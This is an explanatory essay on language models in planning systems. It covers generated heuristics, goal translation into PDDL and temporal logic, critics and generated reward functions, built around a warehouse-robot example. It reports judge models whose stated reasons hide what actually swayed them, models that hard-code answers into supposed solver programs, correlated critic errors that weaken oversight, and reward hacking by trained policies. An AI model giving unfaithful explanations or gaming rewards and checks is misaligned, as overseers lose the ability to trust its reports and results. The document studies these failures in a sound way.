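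The model that wrote the code is as opaque as before. Nobody knows why DeepSeek R1 chose to add 2 and not 1. This matters less than it would if the model were making choices during the search, because the 2 is fixed and visible, and results on the training tasks show how well it works. Corrêa and colleagues also limited the harm a bad heuristic could do by having the planner take the effects of actions from the PDDL description. Every plan it finds is therefore valid for that description, and a poor heuristic only makes the search slower or the plan longer. A later section discusses whether checking generated code is enough in general.

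### Writing the world model beforehand

Language models can write simulators in the same way. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a PDDL description of the available actions, people helped correct it with feedback in ordinary language, and a conventional planner then used it. This approach beat existing methods on two standard planning domains and a household robot task. Corrêa and colleagues describe a related approach by Katz and others, in which a model writes Python functions that list the possible next states and recognise the goal. People had to intervene when the functions were wrong, and the search could handle only small tasks.

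More recent systems write the simulator from experience. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) lists several. WorldCoder builds a Python model of its surroundings as it interacts with them. GIF-MCTS generates such a program from descriptions and recorded runs, then repairs it. OPINE-World checks its program's predictions against recorded events.

EnvSimBench provides a good argument for this approach. Its models were given the relevant code and still mispredicted what it would do, while running the code gave the right result. A warehouse has no source code to run, though, and a program that a language model writes to simulate one may leave out something important, such as the time a forklift needs to turn. The engineer can at least read the program and find that it doesn't account for turning.

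Writing the world model as code doesn't always make the agent perform better. In an earlier study of ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover, Rodionov compared agents that kept their world model as text with agents that kept it as a program. Using a stronger model or allowing more reasoning often mattered more than this choice. So the reason to use code is partly that people can read it, and this advantage shrinks as the program gets longer. The advantage also depends on the agent using the program. Tycho, a system on Rodionov's list, is used to study when an agent should bypass its simulator, and an engineer reading the code of such an agent needs to know whether the agent bypassed it.

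### Judging a plan

The critic's 0.91 comes with no more explanation than the heuristic's 9, but developers can easily ask a critic to write down its reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons mention what influenced the verdict. They showed six language models pairs of answers, each answer with a made-up label such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", and asked which answer was better and why. Then they swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged. If the verdict changed systematically with the labels, the labels had influenced it.

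On questions that ask for factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but none of its written reasons mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by 32 points on the factual questions, and 57 percent of its reasons mentioned the date. On creative writing its choices shifted almost as much, but only 5 percent of its reasons mentioned the date. Labels that named a human, an expert or a language model as the source had smaller effects, and the reasons almost never mentioned them.

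Preferring recent answers can be reasonable, since a medical answer from 2025 is probably better than one from 1950. But a reader still needs to know about the date to understand why one answer won. The experiments used 100 pairs per condition and models that are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current critics. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar tests, found that the written reasons never mentioned the labels.

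This kind of experiment can reveal influences that a trace doesn't record. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a general framework for it, which checks whether both the ranking and the explanation stay the same when irrelevant cues change. The warehouse engineer could submit the same plan twice, once with the note "approved by the day shift" and once without it. If the note raises the score from 0.74 to 0.91, it has probably pushed the plan over the threshold of 0.8, whatever reasons the critic gives. Because the output can vary between runs, the engineer would have to repeat the test several times. A later section covers whether a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its output.

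### When the planner and the critic make the same mistakes

A critic is only useful if it catches mistakes that the planner missed. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad. If the critic misses 20 percent of the bad plans, 20 get through, but if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the planner and its miss rate is 60 percent, 60 get through. In both cases the agent diagram is the same, and the trace shows any bad plan that passes as a plan followed by an approval.

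Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and harder questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even across companies.

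Shared mistakes distort judgements as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could check, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

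Adding more critics doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

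Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how individual and shared errors combine. Suppose two models judge the same false claims, and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims. If the second model errs only on claims that the first also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5 percent, ten times as many. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5 percent.

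Developers often take the critic from a different company in the hope of avoiding shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. It therefore makes more sense to measure how many bad plans a particular critic catches than to rely on it because it comes from another company. RAP and MAP don't combine models from different companies at all, because each uses one model for all its roles.

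A single run can't show how many blind spots two components share. The robot's critic approved a plan that left pallet 7 in front of the fire exit for eleven minutes. It may have misread "keep" in the same way as the goal parser, or it may have overlooked those eleven minutes for a different reason. To estimate how many blind spots the two share, an engineer would need many plans that people had already marked as good or bad.

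Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no such marking. They give each model a claim and, separately, its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, whichever is true. The engineer could ask the robot's critic whether the plan keeps the fire exit free at all times and then, in a new prompt, whether the plan blocks the exit at any time. But a critic that had overlooked the eleven minutes would probably pass, answering yes to the first question and no to the second, just as it would for a plan that really did keep the exit free.

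## How faithfully do language models turn instructions into formal goals and planning domains?

The mistake that the warehouse critic missed came from the goal parser, which had required the fire exit to be clear only at the end of the plan. This kind of mistake is very hard to detect with software.

### A goal file for the warehouse

A PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file describes how the warehouse works in general by defining the types of objects, the predicates (statements about objects that can be true or false) and the actions. The problem file describes one job by listing its objects, starting state and goal.

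Suppose three pallets are left in the loading bay. The domain needs only two predicates: `(at ?p ?x)`, meaning that pallet *p* stands in place *x*, and `(free ?x)`, meaning that place *x* is empty. It also needs one action:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?p - pallet ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?from) (free ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?p ?to) (free ?from)
               (not (at ?p ?from)) (not (free ?to))))
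```

The robot can carry out a move only if the preconditions hold, and the effects describe what changes afterwards. The objects in the problem file are the pallets 7, 8 and 9, three places in the bay, three places in aisle C, and `exit`, the patch of floor in front of the fire exit. At the start, each pallet occupies one place in the bay and everything else is free. Leaving out the deadline, the parser writes this goal:

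```
(:goal (and (free bay1) (free bay2) (free bay3) (free exit)))
```

The planner now searches for a series of moves that ends in a state where all four conditions hold. Many planners stop at the first such series they find, even if a shorter one exists. One of them might return this plan:

| Move | Is the fire exit free afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Pallet 7 from bay 1 to the exit | No |
| Pallet 8 from bay 2 to aisle C | No |
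| Pallet 9 from bay 3 to aisle C | No |
| Pallet 7 from the exit to aisle C | Yes |

This plan is provably valid because the preconditions of every move hold when the robot makes it, and the goal holds at the end. The three earlier rows don't affect the plan's validity, because a PDDL goal applies only to the final state.

A later version of the language, PDDL3, can express what the manager meant:

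```
(:constraints (always (free exit)))
```

If a plan passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, a goal has to hold in sₙ. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) defines an "always" constraint as one that has to hold in every state from s₀ to sₙ, and a "sometime" constraint as one that has to hold in at least one of them. With the constraint in place, the planner has to send pallet 7 straight to aisle C.

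Such constraints can make a task much harder. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which an agent has to reach a red ball. The shortest plan takes 4 actions, but it takes 14 if the agent must also keep a green door locked throughout, visit a certain room, and have a box in another room during that visit or later.

The planner checks even an "always" constraint only in the states before and after each action, so a move that carries a pallet past the fire exit, and perhaps stops there for a minute, wouldn't violate it.

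The planner's guarantee, like that of the verifiers in LLM-Modulo, covers only the formal goal. Nothing guarantees that this goal matches the instruction, which the planner never receives. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) likewise argues that a formal guarantee for a program is impossible if the user's intention exists only in their mind and in imperfect natural language.

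### Dividing the work between a model and a solver

Two proposals from 2023 popularized this division of work. In *LLM+P* (2023), a language model converts a description of a planning problem into PDDL, a classical planner solves the problem, and the system translates the plan back into ordinary language. The paper calls the result "a correct (or optimal) plan" and reports optimal plans for most of its test problems. But the planner can ensure only that the plan is correct for the PDDL file it receives.

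Faithful Chain-of-Thought applies the idea to reasoning more generally. A model first translates the question into a formal language. A separate problem-solving stage then processes the formal text and can explain the steps it took, as *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes. Those steps produced the answer, which is often untrue of the steps in a model's own account of its reasoning, but they don't explain why the model chose that translation. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system, says its reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

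The division is also less clean in practice than in the agent diagram. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to write a program that would solve a problem, and not to solve it themselves. In 85 percent of the 2,000 attempts they examined, the model worked on the solution anyway in its reasoning before writing the program. Usually this was only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer from scratch.

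However, 9 percent of the programs that ran copied part or all of the answer from the model's reasoning, and some only printed it. Those that only printed the answer repeated any errors in it, but they passed the usual output test when it was right, even though no solver had searched for anything. A diagram with a box labelled "solver" would be misleading for these runs.

The problem was mildest in PDDL, where about half of the attempts contained any such solving and it took up only 4 percent of the reasoning. This may be partly because the PDDL prompt already included a correct problem file. For two scheduling tasks, replacing names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" removed 97 percent of the solving without reducing accuracy. The program could look up the real values only when it ran, so the model couldn't hard-code an answer that depended on them.

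### Well-formed but wrong

To measure how often a translation is right, researchers need to compare what PDDL files mean rather than their text, because the same goal can be written in different ways. Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B and block B on the table. One file might list only these two facts, while another adds that nothing is on top of A. If A and B are the only blocks, the extra fact must be true, so both files describe the same goal.

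Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, built a test that recognises such cases:

1. It turns each file's starting state and goal into graphs, which link every fact to the objects it mentions.
2. It adds to each goal graph all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. It joins each file's two graphs, then looks for a way of pairing up the objects in the two files that makes the joined graphs identical.

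If such a pairing exists, the files describe the same task. For descriptions that don't specify which blocks to use, such as "make a tower of height 3", the test accepts any suitable choice.

A program could read 96.1 percent of the files GPT-4o produced, and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent were semantically correct. A planner would therefore have returned a plan for about 70 of the 75 incorrect files in every 100. The best model in the study, a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained for the task, produced semantically correct files 34.2 percent of the time.

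These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models understood the descriptions. Many errors came from models adding object types that the domain didn't use, and scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored types. The models are also from 2024. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but they support this with the same range of 24.8 to 34.2 percent. Their review therefore doesn't show how well newer models translate.

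The Planetarium test compares the model's file with a correct one, so an engineer couldn't run it on the warehouse robot. The robot needs a goal parser because no one has already written the correct file.

### How much better were newer models?

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report much higher scores. They collected 90 goals from colleagues at a company that tests video games, most written by people who had never used PDDL. Half the goals could be expressed in PDDL with the domains provided. For the other half, the right response was to explain why the goal could not be expressed. Six models released in 2025 gave the right kind of response in 92 to 96 percent of cases.

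Planetarium's models had to write the whole problem file, including the starting state. Balyo and colleagues asked only for the goal, since software can read the starting state directly from the game. Because the tasks differed, the rise from 25 to 96 percent doesn't show how much accuracy improved in those two years.

Most of the remaining errors were wrong goal files that would go to the planner with nothing to mark them as wrong. The six models gave 540 answers, and the published percentages imply about 33 errors. Only one was a syntax error. In nine cases, a model refused a goal that PDDL could express, which a user would notice at once. In 18 cases, a model wrote a goal for a request that PDDL could not express, and about five more errors seem to have been wrong goals for requests it could express. These roughly 23 files account for about 70 percent of the errors.

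Many of the inexpressible requests concern what happens on the way to the goal. In one, the tester must destroy the enemy's base within 30 minutes, and in another, check that going through a portal doesn't reduce the player's health. A parser that can write only a final goal can't express "Keep the fire exit free" either, so the best thing the robot's parser could have done was to refuse.

A parser is more likely to refuse a request if its prompt describes refusal as an option. With an earlier prompt, the models often wrote goals for requests that couldn't be expressed in PDDL. Balyo and colleagues reduced these errors by adding examples of why a request might not fit.

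Another option is to let the model write constraints as well as goals. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by adding one constraint to each of 200 simple planning problems. Some constraints changed only the goal, while others applied throughout the plan, such as a limit on the height of every stack of blocks "at any time".

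Adding one constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the study, lost around 30 percent. When models wrote PDDL3, they did worst on constraints that apply throughout a plan, even though the researchers had expected its special notation for these constraints to help. Models also made more syntax errors in PDDL3 than in ordinary PDDL, probably because they see little of it in training. When models could revise files that produced error messages, the remaining mistakes were mainly about meaning, such as leaving out the constraints section.

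So the notation that best fits the manager's instruction is also one that these models handled badly. The rule is simple enough here that an engineer could avoid the notation by removing the exit from the list of places where the robot may put a pallet. Enforcing a rule such as "never leave the exit blocked for more than a minute" would take much more than shortening that list.

### What a planner can and cannot detect

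Developers often send the planner's error messages back to the model and ask it to try again. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a delivery problem. The model's file is well formed and correctly lists the package, the truck and the destination, but it omits a road between two locations. The truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. The planner's messages point to the missing road, the model adds it, and the planner then finds a plan.

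Jiang and colleagues trained each model on correct examples, then tested this loop with up to five rounds of repair on 1,000 problems from 13 domains. The table shows how many of the readable files the planner could solve.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
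| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For the first three models, nearly all of the improvement came from training. Repair helped GPT-OSS most, but only returned it to its starting level. These are small models, and a large one might make better use of the messages.

The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, so it accepts any change that makes the file solvable, even a wrong one. In the delivery example, the missing road really existed, but adding a road that didn't exist would also have ended the loop. Similarly, if the robot's file had the right constraint about the fire exit, but the aisles were too full for any plan to satisfy it, deleting the constraint would get rid of the error message.

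For the warehouse, different mistakes would lead to these results:

| Mistake in the files | Result |
|---|---|
| The goal mentions pallet 9, but the object list omits it | Error message |
| The starting state omits the only free places in aisle C | No plan found |
| The goal empties the wrong bay | A valid plan for the wrong bay |
| The exit has to be free only at the end | A valid plan that may block it |
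| The `move` action doesn't require the new place to be free | A valid plan that may put two pallets in one place |

The last mistake is in the domain file, which describes what the robot can do. Mistakes there affect every later job. They can also make planning easier, because a file that lets the robot put two pallets in the same place gives it more ways to reach its goal.

*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a planning domain one action at a time. A syntax checker and a language model review each action. Classical planners then try to solve a sample problem using the whole domain, and if they all fail, several model instances discuss how to fix the domain. The researchers tested the finished domains on ten new problems for each of ten types of task.

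With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, planners found plans for 95 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent when the model wrote the domain in a single pass. With GPT-5 mini, the figures were 93 and 71 percent. Barman, a cocktail-mixing task, remained difficult. Planners found plans for 47 percent of its problems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 33 percent with GPT-5 mini, though the simpler methods in the comparison solved none.

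The researchers counted a problem as solved if the planner found a plan in the generated domain, but that plan might not work in the correct domain. They therefore also measured what share of the correct preconditions and effects appeared in the generated domains, and the average was 97 to 99 percent. But in a simple task called Movie, planners solved every problem although the generated domains contained only 85 percent of the correct effects. The missing effects may have been harmless there, but the planners' success rate didn't reflect the omissions. The second measure also doesn't include wrong preconditions or effects that the model added.

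*SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a better test for domains that control drones. It checks whether plans from the generated domain work in a correct domain that people have validated, which can reveal missing preconditions. It also checks whether a correct plan works in the generated domain, which can reveal unnecessary restrictions. Like Planetarium's test, this requires a correct version for comparison. Where none exists, engineers could let the robot try some of the plans in a supervised area and watch for moves that fail.

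### Temporal logic

Some agents use linear temporal logic instead of PDDL. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. F means "at some point", so *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) writes the goal of a plan as F(goal). G means "at every point". The manager's instruction becomes

F(bay empty) ∧ G(exit free)

while the parser's mistake corresponds roughly to

F(bay empty ∧ exit free)

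The two formulas contain the same facts, and both are well formed. The difference is in which operator applies to the exit.

Language models also often write temporal logic formulas that are well formed but have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 percent of a specialised system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8 percent were equivalent to the correct formula. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, reached about 15 percent equivalence even with examples in the prompt. Automatic checks also tested whether each formula could be true and was nontrivial. Of the specialised system's formulas, 86.2 percent passed every check, so at least 58 percent passed but were wrong.

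Newer models do much better on some collections of requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models given only a few examples in the prompt got perfect or nearly perfect results on most of its benchmark. They did well when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time frame, but for one requirement they often wrote an if-then statement backwards.

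Reversing an if-then statement can undo a safety rule. Suppose the rule is "if a person enters the aisle, the robot stops". The reversed version is "if the robot stops, a person has entered the aisle", and a robot that never stops satisfies it.

### Asking the person who gave the instruction

Only the manager knows what they meant, so any check on the meaning has to involve them at some point. The parser could have prevented the mistake by asking whether the exit must stay free the whole time or only when the job is finished. But a parser asks such a question only if it detects both readings. Balyo and colleagues told their models to report ambiguous goals, and deliberately included one, a request for an army of five "tanks". A parser that takes "keep" to describe the final state, without considering another reading, will not report an ambiguity.

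The manager may also need to change the instruction, even if it was translated accurately. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) treats translating accurately and matching the user's intention as separate aims, and lets users revise their requirement after seeing the formal result. Suppose a delivery driver has left a pallet in front of the fire exit. The first state then violates the constraint that the exit is "always" clear, so no plan can satisfy it. The manager probably wants the robot to clear the exit first and keep it clear from then on.

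Another option is to translate the formal text back into ordinary language and ask the user to confirm it. *U-Define* (2026) recommends doing this and also showing which words of the instruction led to which part of the formula. In its user study, people did not find planning with translated rules any harder. This is encouraging for usability, but it doesn't show how many wrong translations people would catch.

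The wording of the back-translation strongly affects whether a reader notices an error. Mantenoglou and colleagues turn PDDL into English with fixed templates, which they built for testing models. Their template for an "always" constraint begins "The following expression must hold in every state", while a goal appears as a situation to bring about. The English is clumsy, but it would let the manager see that the robot's file sets no requirement for the time before the job is finished. A language model would write a smoother sentence, perhaps "Clear the bay and keep the fire exit free", and the manager would happily confirm it even though the file was wrong.

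## What goes wrong when a language model writes the reward function?

A goal file is only useful to an agent with a planner. Many robots instead run a policy, a neural network that chooses each action directly. Engineers train the policy with a reward function, a short program that gives points after every step. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts many thousands of times in a simulator, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to more points become more likely.

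The simplest reward gives a point when the task is finished. But a policy that starts out acting at random may never finish and so never get a point to learn from. Engineers add smaller rewards for progress, called reward shaping. People find this difficult. In a 2023 survey of reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 percent said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were suboptimal. In the same year, several groups had language models write the rewards.

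### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Their program repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The program trains a separate policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A success measure that people wrote, such as whether the robot completed the task, scores each policy.
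4. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and summarises how each term of that reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives this reward and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

The search ran for five rounds and was repeated five times, producing up to 400 rewards per task. The results matched or beat expert-written rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent.

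Two other projects from 2023 had similar success. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) matched or beat expert rewards on 13 of 17 object-handling tasks. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) reliably solved 90 percent of its 17 tasks. In that system, GPT-4 only set the numbers in ready-made reward terms, and a planning program worked out the best actions while the robot moved.

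Xie and colleagues call their reward code highly interpretable, and a programmer can say what each line calculates. One of Eureka's rewards, for a robot hand that turns an object, multiplies a score for the object's rotation by 0.5 and a score for the nearest fingertip's distance by 0.3, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. The programmer would find it much harder to say how a policy's behavior would change if the 0.3 were 0.6.

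### A reward for the loading bay

Suppose the warehouse engineer replaces the robot's planner with a trained policy, and a language model writes this reward:

```
reward = 1.0 * pallets_taken_out - 0.1 * exit_blocked
```

The first term counts the pallets that left the bay during the step. The second is 1 if a pallet is blocking the fire exit and 0 otherwise. The code subtracts nothing when the robot brings a pallet back, though both terms look sensible.

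Say that a round trip to aisle C takes 20 steps. The fire exit is closer, so a round trip there takes 8 steps, and the pallet blocks the exit for 5 of them. Over 1,000 steps, the robot can earn:

| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Take all nine pallets to aisle C, then stop | 9 |
| Carry one pallet to aisle C and back, 50 times | 50 |
| Carry one pallet to the fire exit and back, 125 times | 62.5 |

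Each trip to the exit earns 1 point and incurs a 0.5-point penalty. In the highest-scoring of these three behaviours, the robot never clears the bay and keeps blocking the exit. If the robot could run forever, it would earn points without limit.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a well-known precedent. An agent in a boat-racing game got points for collecting items as well as for winning, so it circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race.

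Eureka's selection step would probably catch the pallet loop, because a policy that never empties the bay would fail any reasonable success measure. But it wouldn't catch a policy that blocks the exit while emptying the bay, unless the measure also included keeping the exit clear. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a success measure may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting policy was slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

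### Generated rewards that failed

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a case very similar to the pallet loop. An agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward that included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 percent of attempts.

Haiku's rewards still helped on this task overall. Success averaged 58 percent across ten of them, compared with 2 percent for the simple reward without shaping, but it varied enormously from one reward to another. On a task with lava to avoid, the generated rewards lowered success from 64 to 38 percent.

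Better models and prompts reduce the problem. When the prompt explained every action and warned about common mistakes, average success on the key-and-door task was 79 percent with Haiku, 91 percent with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a second task, set in a corridor, the figures were 52, 84 and 63 percent, so a model that writes nearly perfect rewards for one task can do much worse on another.

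Some failures are harder to measure because the instruction describes a style of movement. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) note that a four-legged robot told to trot might drag its hind legs and still earn a high reward for moving forward. They reran Eureka with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored the trained policies with separate measures, based largely on when each foot touched the ground. The trot scored 80 percent, but a canter scored 0.8 percent and a sideways crab walk 1.8 percent.

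The paper's own method shows videos of each trained policy to another model, which describes what looks wrong. With this feedback and a record of earlier attempts, the scores for canter and crab walk rose to 71 and 48 percent. Watching the policy clearly helps, but a model can also misjudge a video. Three video models that rated the finished policies gave one competing method's trot an average of 3.9 out of 5, though it had scored 0 percent on the separate measure.

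### Why reading the code is a weaker test

Anyone who knew PDDL could see the mistake in the robot's goal file without running a planner. But the pallet reward has a missing line and a badly chosen ratio between two numbers, and to notice these, a reader has to work out which behaviour would earn the most points, which is the problem training is supposed to solve.

Whether a fault does harm also depends on training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies language models as judges, points out that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. The same is true of reward code. The engineer can calculate from the code that the pallet loop earns 50 points, but can't tell from it whether the policy will ever happen to carry a pallet back into the bay.

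Reading and testing the reward code before training is still worthwhile. An engineer who remembers the boat example would probably ask what happens when a pallet comes back. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a set of tests caught three exploits in a draft reward before training began. But people can only write tests for exploits they have thought of. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that an agent searched the training environments for weaknesses and found many that the developers had not seen during training.

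Comparing the code with what an expert would write can also mislead. In a few cases, Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' (they tended to be high where the experts' were low) but produced much better policies. A reviewer who trusted the expert's version would have rejected them.

Correcting each bad incentive separately may not be enough either. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) studied a game in which two cooks must make soup together. The game's built-in reward, which people wrote, gives 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one nobody ordered. Policies trained on it delivered 407 soups in 150 test games, and every soup was worthless. Nearly all contained a single onion, although the recipe needed three.

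The researchers measured how many points the reward gave for each useless action compared with standing still, and gave the figures to GPT-6.1 Sol. The model first revised the reward to penalise the useless actions. The worthless soups disappeared, but the cooks delivered no good ones either. They began delivering good soups after another revision gave the cook who supplied the ingredients a share of the points for putting them in the pot.

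The researchers tested the effect of that share in a separate comparison, keeping the team's total points for each event the same and changing only who received them. The average score was 65.6 when both cooks shared the points and 0.4 when only the cook who performed the action received them. Someone who read the code and checked only which events earned points, and how many in total, would have found no difference between the two versions.

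### Rewards with a guarantee

One way to prevent loops is to restrict the form of the shaping. Let Φ(s) be a score for how much progress the robot has made in state *s*. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the code adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the warehouse, Φ could be the number of pallets outside the bay. If γ is 0.99 and three pallets are already outside, taking out a fourth earns 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96 points. Bringing it back earns 0.99 × 3 − 4 = −1.03, so the round trip loses points.

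Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best under the original reward. When the training program adds up the discounted points for a long run, the Φ terms cancel except for the one from the starting state, which the policy can't affect. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the proof to scores from a language model. Wrong scores can slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best, no matter how wrong they are. Eureka and Text2Reward let the model write any formula, so their rewards have no such guarantee.

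The guarantee preserves the original reward, including any mistakes in it. Someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for blocking the fire exit, and if the original reward deducts only 0.1 per step, the best policy may still block it.

In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) give the robot a reward for finishing that is at least ten times the number of steps in an attempt. This makes finishing worth far more than staying in a state that earns bonuses. For the warehouse robot, with 1,000 steps per attempt, the reward would be at least 10,000 points.

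This would make the pallet loop pointless but the exit penalty almost irrelevant. With a discount of 0.99, finishing one step sooner raises the value of the final reward by about 1 percent, which is far more than 0.1 points, so training would favor blocking the exit whenever this saved time. In this system, GPT-4 also writes the test for whether the task is finished, so a wrong test would give the largest reward for the wrong outcome.

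### A second network

A language model wrote the reward code, and training used that code to produce a policy. The policy is also an opaque network, with weights no easier to read than the language model's. Only the policy runs when the robot works in the warehouse, so the engineer could delete the reward code without changing the robot's movements.

Reward code for a trained policy is less informative than the heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote for a planner, because the planner runs those heuristics on every state it evaluates. The system that Yu and colleagues built is also easier to explain, because its planning program uses the reward to choose actions while the robot moves. An engineer can therefore calculate how many points the program expected from a plan. If a trained policy sets pallet 7 down in front of the exit, the engineer can calculate how many points this would have earned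 in training, but can't tell whether the policy did it for that reason.

Even if the reward function has no mistakes, we can't tell from it what the policy learned. Suppose the fire exit was on the east wall in every simulated warehouse. A policy that keeps the exit clear and one that keeps the east wall clear would earn the same points throughout training. They would behave differently only in a building with the exit somewhere else, and the reward code wouldn't show which policy the robot has.

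Two rewards that rank every outcome the same way can also produce policies of different quality. Turcato and colleagues trained a simulated point to move to a target, with a reward equal to a constant bonus minus the distance to the target. The size of the bonus didn't affect which positions earned more reward, but policies learned much less well with a bonus of 10 than with a bonus of 1, because the differences in distance were small compared with the total reward.

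Wang and colleagues estimated how much a policy's performance depends on the choice of reward compared with chance in training. They trained policies with every combination of five generated rewards and five random starting points. The choice of reward accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in success on the key-and-door task, but only about 7 percent of the variation in score on a task with a one-legged hopping robot. These estimates are rough because each task had only 25 runs, but they suggest that the reward code's influence on performance varies widely between tasks.

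Good results don't show what a policy has learned. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models often earned a high visible reward while doing poorly on the hidden objective, and some that appeared to behave safely had misunderstood the situation. Further reinforcement learning did not correct these failures.

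Engineers can avoid the second network by having a coding agent revise a program instead. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the agent observes a single attempt at a task, rewrites its program and tries again. This takes much less compute than Eureka's repeated training and leaves a program that people can read, but it performs less well on tasks that benefit from large amounts of reinforcement learning.

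## Is it enough to check what the model wrote, without understanding the model?

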